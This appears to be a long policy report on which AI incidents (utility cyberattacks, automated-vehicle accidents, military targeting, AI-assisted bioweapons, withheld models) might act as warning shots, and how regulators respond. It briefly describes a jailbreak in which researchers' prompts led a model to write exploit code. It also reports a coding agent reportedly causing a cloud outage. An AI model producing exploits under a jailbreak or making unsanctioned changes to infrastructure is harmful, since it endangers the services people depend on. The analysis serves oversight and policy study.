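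Defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws in their own systems, often with better information, and fix them before anyone attacks. An attack by people using an obedient model is limited evidence about AI systems that pursue their own aims. It would be odd to treat it as proof of that danger when ordinary security could have prevented it.

The main weakness is that many utilities can't use these advantages. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) cites the security company Tenable's view that small utilities usually lack dedicated security staff and have tight budgets. An AI tool that finds flaws is not much help to a town with nobody to fix them. If attackers improve every few months and utilities replace equipment every decade or two, the gap between attackers and utilities could grow even while spending rises.

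People who want to halt AI development can fairly reply that better water security does not stop developers from building more dangerous models. Their argument would be stronger if well-defended services kept failing, because the public might then doubt that defence could keep up. So far, the services that have failed were poorly defended, so the obvious response is to improve their defences.

### Where preparation could help

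*Forensic evidence* of AI use is quickly lost if a utility wipes its equipment to restore service. Investigators could give small utilities a simple way to copy logs before wiping anything. They could also agree in advance on wording that distinguishes "attackers used AI", "AI saved them time" and "they could not have done this without AI". Journalists will probably merge these conclusions unless the official report separates them clearly.

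*Developers' logs* may be the best evidence when the attackers used a commercial model. In autumn 2024, according to HeadTopics, OpenAI blocked accounts that it linked to Iranian hackers researching industrial equipment. But a developer may keep only the conversations that its filters flagged, and attackers who use several models spread the evidence across companies. A fast legal procedure for preserving logs after a major attack would help, provided it was too narrow to allow general surveillance of users. It would not help investigate attacks that used downloaded models.

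*Early access for defenders* means letting them use a powerful model before the public can. The companies that make industrial controllers would probably benefit most, since they can fix a flaw for thousands of customers at once. Early access would have helped Braham or Plymouth less if their weak point, as elsewhere, was a controller that anyone on the internet could reach. Small utilities probably need visits from an engineer more than they need a better model.

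Changing *incident-reporting law* could take little effort. The August advisory by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA lists what organisations should include in a report, such as the time, the type of activity and the number of people affected. The list doesn't include signs of AI use, even though the advisory is about AI-generated scripts. An optional question about AI use, with space for evidence, would gradually produce a base rate for reported incidents. It would need an "unknown" answer, because few small utilities could tell whether an attacker had used AI.

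Backup plans did the most to limit the harm in Minnesota. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept running because staff switched to manual control. On 28 July, CISA and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts published advice on isolating vital systems so they can keep working after a breach. Utilities need to practise this while they still employ people who know how to run the pumps by hand.

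A utility with a good backup plan turns a possible disaster into a near miss, which the public may never hear about. That is better for the people who drink the water, but it makes the attack less likely to persuade anyone of a larger danger. Regulators can preserve some of the warning by requiring utilities to report attacks they contained through manual operation and to estimate what would have happened without it.

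## Fatal failures of AI in infrastructure, transport and the military

A water plant can also fail without an attacker if the AI that runs or maintains it makes a mistake. LEAP's forecasters named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the most likely causes of a harm event. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their forecasts doesn't describe a typical error. An AI system that controls equipment directly might, for example, act on a false reading. Another might change software that many other systems depend on, as Amazon's coding tool Kiro reportedly did in December 2025.

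A machine that acts on a false reading could kill 50 people within minutes. A bad software change can spread further, but it will usually cause financial losses rather than deaths, and those losses would have to reach $100 billion to pass LEAP's threshold. Regulators responded differently to two well-documented accidents with automated vehicles.

### Two crashes and a grounded fleet

The Boeing 737 MAX carried flight software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in very similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

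MCAS followed fixed rules, so most people would not call it AI. It is still a useful precedent because an automated system acted on false information and the people in charge didn't know enough to stop it. Congressional investigators accused Boeing of concealing the software's existence from pilots, according to KSL's *US House report*.

Eight days after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond if the plane pushed its own nose down, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. In December, before the second crash, FAA analysts predicted another 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The plan was to fix it by July 2019 and rely on pilots until then. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the planes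 between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet would fly for 30 years. Fifteen crashes would then average one every two years, and the chance of at least one in the seven months before the planned fix would be

1 − exp(−0.5 × 7/12) ≈ 25%

The FAA's figure for those months would have been lower, because the fleet was still growing. But even a much smaller chance of a crash seems high for a passenger plane. A tripwire could have helped, such as a rule grounding a plane when its predicted crash rate passes a stated level. Instead, in February, an FAA draft review found that MCAS complied with the regulations, and officials told two members of Congress that the first crash was a "one-off".

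After the second crash, China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days. The FAA waited for data, and on the evening of 12 March it said it had found "no systemic performance issues". The next morning, Boeing showed officials the two flight paths laid over each other. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, which is when MCAS can operate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon, before anyone had read the second plane's flight recorder.

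The FAA's administrator later testified that the agency hadn't known the root cause after the first crash, but he acknowledged in written answers that it knew a faulty sensor had activated MCAS. The agency had the evidence it needed to see the danger in the autumn of 2018, so the recorded data was probably not the main obstacle. It trusted pilots to cope with the danger, although one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a test and called the result "catastrophic".

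The grounding was still in force 18 months later, and by then Boeing and the FAA had found other faults, including wires that ran too close together. Boeing lost billions of dollars, as Levin reported in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020).

### One injury and a suspended permit

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian beneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

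California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video it saw at the meeting ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the later movement from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended the permit on 24 October.

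The order had two legal grounds: the cars were unsafe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It took effect immediately, and asking for a hearing would not have delayed it. To get the permit back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the faults. According to The Robot Report (2023), the DMV said there was "no set time for a suspension".

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after an accident that injured one person, whereas the FAA grounded the MAX 135 days after its first crash, by which time 346 people had died. Part of the reason is that few people depended on Cruise, while 59 airlines flew the MAX. The FAA itself had also certified the plane, so grounding it meant admitting a mistake. And the second ground for suspending Cruise required no engineering analysis. If Cruise had shown the whole video, it might well have kept its permit, at least for longer.

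The recording also settled attribution by distinguishing the first collision from the 20 feet of dragging that followed. Without it, the incident would have looked like just a hit-and-run by a human driver, which was only part of what happened.

Cruise stopped all its American robotaxi services within days. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that GM had already lost $1.9 billion on Cruise that year. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024. The accident was probably not the only reason, because a profitable business might have survived a suspension.

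Cruise hired a law firm to examine its dealings with regulators and an engineering company to find the cause of the accident. In January 2024, a judge at the state utilities regulator directed it to file the law firm's report with a proposed settlement, as Cruise (2024) acknowledged when it released the report. Publishing the report didn't guarantee that the public got an accurate account. Luu, an engineer who read five news stories and then skimmed the report, suspected that the writers of four had not read it.

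### Licences, investigators and recorders

Both regulators could withdraw permission to operate, and both had recorded data that people outside the company could examine. General-purpose AI has these safeguards mainly when it is part of a product that already needed approval. The table gives rough judgements for the United States in 2026, and individual cases will differ.

| Use of AI | Can an authority stop it quickly? | Who investigates an accident? | What records exist? |
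|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi in California | Yes, by suspending a permit | State and federal agencies | Video and sensor data |
| Software in an approved medical device | Usually, for that device | The manufacturer and the device regulator | Varies by device |
| Coding agent that can change a cloud service | There is no licence to withdraw | Usually the company itself | Company logs |
| Chatbot that advises staff at a power plant | Not the chatbot, though a regulator might restrict the plant | Depends on the type of plant | Logs, if the plant or the developer kept them |

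The coding agent is the weakest case, but also the closest to what LEAP's forecasters feared. Amazon and people familiar with the matter gave different accounts of Kiro's part in the December outage, and no accident investigator was responsible for deciding between them.

Governments have some ways to restrict a model itself. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power took effect in August 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that some LEAP forecasters saw it as the earliest plausible basis for a government to restrict a release. Neither power comes with crash investigators, so officials deciding whether to use it might have to rely on the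 developer's account of what went wrong.

Taking a model out of service would also be harder than grounding a plane. The FAA knew how many MAX aircraft existed and which airlines flew them. A developer knows who its customers are but may not know that one of them uses its model to run pumps, and nobody has a list of the places where people use a downloaded model. Airlines could fly other planes while the MAX was grounded, but a hospital may be unable to switch off a model if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

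Regulators could prepare for this without a new licensing system for AI. They could require operators of essential services to record which model and version they use, log its inputs and actions, and practise working without it. Governments could also decide in advance who may order a suspension across several industries and what evidence they would need. People who worry about overreaction have good reason to support such a rule if it also states what a company must show to resume, as California's did, and ends a suspension automatically if investigators find nothing.

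### Targeting software, drones and armed robots

LEAP ranked military systems as the next most likely cause. A single mistake in war could easily kill 50 people, but the deaths might not convince anyone that AI poses a larger danger. There are already two candidates for a military warning shot: the reported use of AI targeting in the strike on an Iranian primary school, and the chatbot error behind the reported plan to intercept a Chinese ship.

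The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which began development in 2017. It combines information from many sensors, and by one estimate about 80,000 personnel now use it. Image-recognition models reportedly made targeting ten times faster, and language models made it another five times faster. Suppose a team used to review ten targets in an eight-hour shift, or one every 48 minutes. If the two gains multiply and the team stays the same size, it would have to review 500 targets per shift, with less than a minute for each. People could then approve every strike and still have little control over the targets. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, links the faster pace to a growing risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation.

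Secrecy makes it harder for military AI failures to cause alarm. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Armed forces have investigators, keep records and can stop using a system overnight. But they also decide what to publish, and they have reasons to withhold an error in targeting software, since disclosing it would embarrass them and give an enemy useful information.

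Gradual adoption also weakens public reaction. Small drones have hunted soldiers in Ukraine since 2024. Russian soldiers have since surrendered to ground robots, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. A decade ago any of these events might have caused an outcry, but the press mostly covered them as defence-industry news. The same may be happening in policing, where drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response.

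Robots also offer a military advantage. Ukraine's General Staff credits them with reducing casualties among its soldiers by up to 30%. People who see robots destroyed instead of soldiers will probably want their own army to buy them, and a government that sees a rival's system work will want a better one.

Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd in a wealthy democracy could still shock people there, because the crowd would be their fellow citizens and decades of films have made such scenes frightening. But much of the blame would probably fall on the police force and the manufacturer. Linking the robots to frontier AI would require evidence that advanced models had designed, trained or operated them.

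A sudden jump in AI capability might alarm defence ministries more than the public. Advanced AI could write much better control software for drones that armies already own, so that one upgraded drone could defeat ten others or kill a heavily guarded leader. Most governments would probably respond by spending more on AI.

A near miss between nuclear powers seems more likely to lead to limits on military AI, because both sides would have been in danger, as they were in the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and China could use their new channel for AI incidents to agree in advance on which records they would exchange after an accidental attack. Without such an agreement, each side would have to rely on the other's claim that a machine error caused the attack.

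### The talks on autonomous weapons

Unlike most other AI risks, autonomous weapons already have an international forum and a partly written proposal. The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. For more than a decade, its members have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. These weapons need not use AI, and they do not include armed drones that a person steers and fires.

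Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, an expert group agreed on elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons but not on whether it should be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the convention's consensus rule, a single objection can block a decision.

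The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a resolution doesn't need everyone's consent.

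Given that majority, supporters of a ban on some autonomous weapons could instead leave the consensus process after a shocking incident, as the states that banned landmines did. The countries with the most advanced systems would probably stay out. But Ukraine, although at war, is among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

Many policy proposals for military AI already exist (Kingdon's "policy stream"), which makes it easier to predict what a military accident would lead to. Diplomats would use the text they already have, which covers human control over weapons and would not slow the development of frontier models. Such an accident could therefore bring about much of the weapons regulation that advocates hope for, but it would do almost nothing for people who want a halt to frontier AI.

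### Whether an accident teaches anything about better AI

Regulators responded narrowly to both civil accidents. The FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the MAX could fly again. KQED reported that the DMV's order covered only Cruise and not its competitor Waymo. This was fair, since Waymo's cars had not dragged anyone, but it also resembles how other countries treated Three Mile Island as an American failing.

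Better AI might even have prevented both accidents. A taxi that detected the person underneath it would have stayed where it was, and flight software that compared several instruments could have identified the broken sensor. An engineer could reasonably conclude that more capable AI would prevent such accidents, so a fatal accident could speed up development.

Some of the causes were failures of oversight, which better software would not fix and which could recur with any technology. Boeing overestimated how quickly pilots would react, the authorities accused both companies of withholding information, and the FAA's reviewers found that a dangerous system complied with the rules. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on more than 200 recorded cases. It argues that less powerful systems also pose a significant risk when people design or deploy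 them irresponsibly, and recommends reporting incidents to learn from them.

MCAS and the taxi did roughly what their designers had programmed them to do, in situations the designers had not planned for, so neither accident is evidence that AI will deceive people or pursue aims of its own. The Hugging Face breach is much better evidence about that danger, though it killed nobody. Legislators who wait for deaths before taking loss of control seriously may therefore see fatal accidents from which they learn mainly about sensors.

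Accident investigators could make the wider lesson clearer by also stating in every report whether a more capable system would have avoided the accident or made it worse, and whether unrelated products built on the same model have failed in the same way. If a hospital's scheduling software and a utility's control system ran on the same model and both ignored an instruction to stop, the fault would probably lie in the model. Fixing either product would then leave the fault in every other product built on that model.

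## A disease outbreak caused with AI help

An epidemic started with AI help could kill far more people than the accidents and attacks described so far, but forecasters think it is much less likely. LEAP's panel ranked the deliberate use of AI as a weapon near the bottom of its expected causes of a harm event. The most detailed forecasts are about epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, and an epidemic that large would come too late to serve as a warning.

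### What experts expected in 2025

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which language models had gained particular abilities by early 2026, and for some scenarios with added safeguards.

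| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The top forecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards were a package. AI companies would keep their frontier models private and make it harder to trick them into giving dangerous answers, and companies that make DNA to order would have to check their customers and orders. On the median figures, this package removes about 89% of the added risk:

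(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89

The forecasts don't show which measure in the package accounts for most of its effect. The package also assumes that frontier models are private, but people can already download capable models that nobody can recall.

OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey, though most participants had expected this to take until after 2030. By April 2026, an early version of GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% on the troubleshooting test and beaten every expert who had taken it, according to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that runs the test. The institute thinks models have probably also reached a second ability on its list, answering long questions about biological threats.

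The risk now may be lower than 1.5% a year. A forecaster who gave both 0.3% and 1.5% can't have thought the condition more than 20% likely, since a fifth of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Such a forecaster would have found the condition surprising, and might have been imagining a world in which AI was advancing quickly in every way that matters for biology. Passing one written test early is weaker evidence of risk than such broad progress would be.

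Even 1.5% a year adds up to only about 7% over five years. The Delphi panel gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030, but Axios describes that category as also including chemical weapons and nuclear explosives, so the 21% is not a forecast for epidemics alone.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models help people who have hardly any laboratory experience. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together imitate the process of building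 a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

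The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Participants' opinions also suggest the models were less useful than their test scores implied. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped less, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

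*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares 77 forecasters' predictions with the trial's results. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with models to succeed. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, but their median of 16% was still three times the true figure.

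The same people forecast the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

By the time of this survey, a model had already matched the virologists on the written test, yet the median forecast was 0.3%, not the 1.5% the earlier panel had expected in that case. The panels were different, and some forecasters may not have known about the test result. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical future trial in which half of the novices succeeded, the median rose to 1.3%, close to the earlier panel's figure. The earlier panel may have assumed that a model with expert answers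 would give novices something close to an expert's practical skill, which the actual trial suggests was wrong for mid-2025 models.

Those models are now more than a year old, and no one has published a trial of this kind with 2026 models. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices using models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, though these forecasters had just overestimated its effect in the original trial.

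### The developers' thresholds

AI companies publish whether they judge a model to have crossed a biological *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

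Anthropic was already less sure in June, when it called its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the model's system card. It thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI's "High" threshold, quoted by BGR, is closer to CB-1 because it concerns meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. OpenAI raised its rating for such weapons in 2025.

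These thresholds can change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic used to define CB-2 by whether a model could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new definition is whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new definition is more precise, but it also looks harder to meet. A forecast that Anthropic would declare CB-2 by a given date would have changed meaning when the definition changed.

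At first sight, CB-1 seems to contradict the laboratory trial. Part of the explanation is that Mythos 5.1 came out a year after the trial and is much more capable. The two also measure different things, as does most of the other evidence:

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting test | Whether a model gives good answers | Whether anyone can use them |
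| Laboratory trial | Whether novices can carry out separate tasks | Obtaining materials, combining the steps, and help to trained biologists |
| CB-1 and CB-2 | A developer's judgement of what help a model could give | Whether anyone will try, and whether safeguards would stop them |
| 2025 expert survey | Opinions about the whole path to an epidemic | Direct measurement of any part of it |

Results also differ from step to step. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models beat people who had only the internet, and even beat experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. An older experiment by RAND (2024) found no significant difference in quality between the attack plans that people wrote with and without the models of the time.

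Some critics argue that novices are the wrong people to test, because a trained biologist needs much less help to become dangerous. SecureBio's testers gave this some support. They thought GPT-5.5 was probably of limited value to novices because it tends to offer general direction while withholding practical detail, but that the general direction could still help experienced people. A laboratory trial with experienced people would be harder to justify ethically, because a successful one would train the people the critics are worried about.

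GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to connect the links with a model of a lone attacker. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The added risk comes to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic:

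12,000 ÷ (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

### Smaller events that could be warnings

An average of 1.4 million deaths is far too high a toll for a useful warning. An epidemic can keep spreading after it has killed enough people to persuade a legislature to act, and COVID-19 showed that even millions of deaths may not lead governments to prepare for the next one. In February 2025, NTI, a security nonprofit, ran an exercise with senior leaders on an AI-enabled attack in which the fictional death toll was 60 million.

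A warning shot in this field would have to be something smaller, such as a plot that police stop, an infection in a makeshift laboratory, or a failed release. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to attack the Tokyo subway with botulinum toxin. RAND writes that the attack failed because the cult did not understand the bacterium. People remember the cult for its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the same subway, which killed commuters. A failed biological attack can go unnoticed.

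A foiled plot is probably the best candidate for a warning shot. The police would have a suspect, a computer and perhaps a confession, so they could establish AI's role much more easily than after an epidemic. But nobody would have been hurt, and officials could reasonably say that the system had worked. Security services might also keep the details secret to protect their sources or avoid giving others ideas. An infection in a makeshift laboratory would frighten people nearby more, but investigators would first have to discover the laboratory.

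The closest available forecasts cover only events that kill many people. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and biorisk experts expected fewer than one laboratory escape that killed 1,000 people by 2050, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The experts expected more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. None of these forecasts is specific to events involving AI, and none includes foiled plots.

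A rough calculation shows why a forecast of foiled plots would be valuable. Suppose that AI raises the annual risk by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that the whole increase comes from deliberate attacks. If 50 attempts fail or get caught for every one that causes an epidemic (an invented ratio), we would expect about 0.6 failures a year, and a 45% chance of at least one in any given year. Several years without a known case would then be evidence that the risk is lower, that attackers rarely fail, or that failures stay hidden. A usable forecasting question might be whether, before 2029, prosecutors in a G20 country will charge someone with preparing a biological attack and publish evidence that the accused used a language model to do it.

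### Could anyone show that AI was involved?

More than six years after COVID-19 appeared, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it spread from animals or from a laboratory. China has not shared all the early records that could help settle the question. After an AI-enabled attack, investigators would need to show that people caused the outbreak, identify them, find that they had used AI, and establish that the AI made a difference. If each step had an even chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded, the chance of completing all four would be about 6%.

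If investigators had a suspect, they could use a developer's records to find out what the person asked, when, and whether the model refused. The records would not show what the person then did in a laboratory or, as with cyberattacks, what they asked another company's model or a downloaded one.

Records are a poor way to find a suspect in the first place. Students and vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as an attacker. Suppose a million people ask a model about microbiology and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that flags nine of the ten and only 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 1,009 people, more than 99% of them harmless.

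The hardest step may be showing that AI mattered. If a model multiplies the chance of success by *r*, and never causes anyone to fail, then the share of successful people who needed it is

1 − 1/r

For the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42, that share is about 30%. So even if investigators proved that a successful attacker had used a model like those in the trial, the attacker could probably have managed that task without it. At the top of the interval, 2.62, the share is 62%. It might well be higher for newer models, but finding out would require another trial.

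### Screening, records and detection

*DNA synthesis screening* means checking who orders custom-made DNA and what they order. Its big advantage over safeguards on models is that it also covers people who use downloaded models or no AI at all. Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed making it universal in the United States, with mandatory reports when a customer fails the checks and a central system that can compare orders. The reports would also start to provide a base rate for foiled attempts. People who want open models and people who want to halt frontier development could both support universal screening, though the second group would regard it as a stopgap.

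*Retention of flagged conversations* matters because biological work is slow. Most novices in the trial did not finish even the simplified tasks in eight weeks, so a company that deletes its records after 30 days could lose evidence of the early part of a plot before anyone falls ill. Keeping flagged conversations for several years would help, but a store of scientists' questions about disease would attract hackers and governments that want it for other purposes. Requiring a court order for access would reduce the risk of misuse by governments.

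Investigators would also need a protocol for sharing these records. Developers and health authorities could agree in advance who may request a search, how quickly companies must answer, and how to search several companies' records at once. An independent biologist could decide what is safe to publish. The protocol should require a public answer when the search finds nothing, since rumours that AI caused a natural outbreak could lead to bad policy. That answer would have to mention that the search could not cover downloaded models.

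*Outbreak detection* would give investigators earlier samples and more reliable records of the first cases, which could help them trace the source. The Belfer Center also recommends an AI-enabled detection system. Detection would save lives in natural epidemics too, so even a government that thought the 0.3% forecast was much too high could justify paying for it.

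## Warnings without physical harm: test results, withheld models and job losses

A company or government can also raise the alarm by disclosing what a model can do, before anyone has used it to cause harm. Such a warning is much easier to attribute to AI than an epidemic is, because the disclosure is about AI. It is harder to judge how much danger a test result indicates. In June 2026 the US government acted on such a disclosure within three days of a model's release, and the evidence now looks weak.

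### A withheld model and an 18-day suspension

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The company let only selected organisations use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June about 200 organisations, including the US government, had access, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026).

A company that withholds a model gives up sales, which makes its claim that the model is dangerous fairly credible. But withholding a model is also good publicity, and most outsiders could not check the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters on the LEAP panel took the limited release as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level and that governments would soon step in, while others thought companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action.

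On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received a US government directive to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

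The directive was an export control, a rule that normally keeps sensitive technology from foreign buyers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of such powers against a specific frontier model. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that this convinced officials that users would soon unlock the model's more dangerous hacking abilities.

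Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in that result, but CyberScoop also found it odd that the government had reacted so strongly to abilities that existing models already had. The officials' worry about the future was more reasonable, because Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

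On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The group consisted of over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which makes the model somewhat less useful to people defending their own software. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, warn it about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for testing. These promises are voluntary, and some extend work already under way.

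The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although Congress had not set up any approval process for AI models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

People who fear overreaction could cite this as a very clear example. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. People who want a halt might see that as a reason to support the standard, but the models were back within three weeks.

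### A forecast that missed by three days

LEAP's ninth wave closed on 10 June, two days before the directive. In it, experts forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. If the directive had arrived on 8 June, the question might well have resolved about four years before the median date.

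If "by 2028" means the end of that year, the panel's answer implies a chance of about 11% a year, or 1% a month. Something very close to the event happened within two days, which suggests that the median date was too late. The forecasters who expected early action were right about the timing, but the restriction took the form expected by those who predicted a long wait, who had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

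*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked soon afterwards to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This is another borderline case because a company that agrees to such a request restricts its own release, and forecasters could disagree about whether that counts as a government restriction. It would be clearer to ask separate questions about orders that block a release, orders that withdraw a released model, and official requests that a company accepts.

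### What the release of ChatGPT led to

ChatGPT's release had earlier caused alarm without an accident. Its underlying model was only slightly better than ones OpenAI already sold to software developers, but now anyone could try it.

Alarm about ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 led to new safety institutes and changes to Europe's AI Act, but not to a pause in AI development. An open letter in March 2023 asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer did so, and investment in AI grew quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the American response ended around the time Biden left office, but the European rules, which were law, survived.

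### What people say would change their minds

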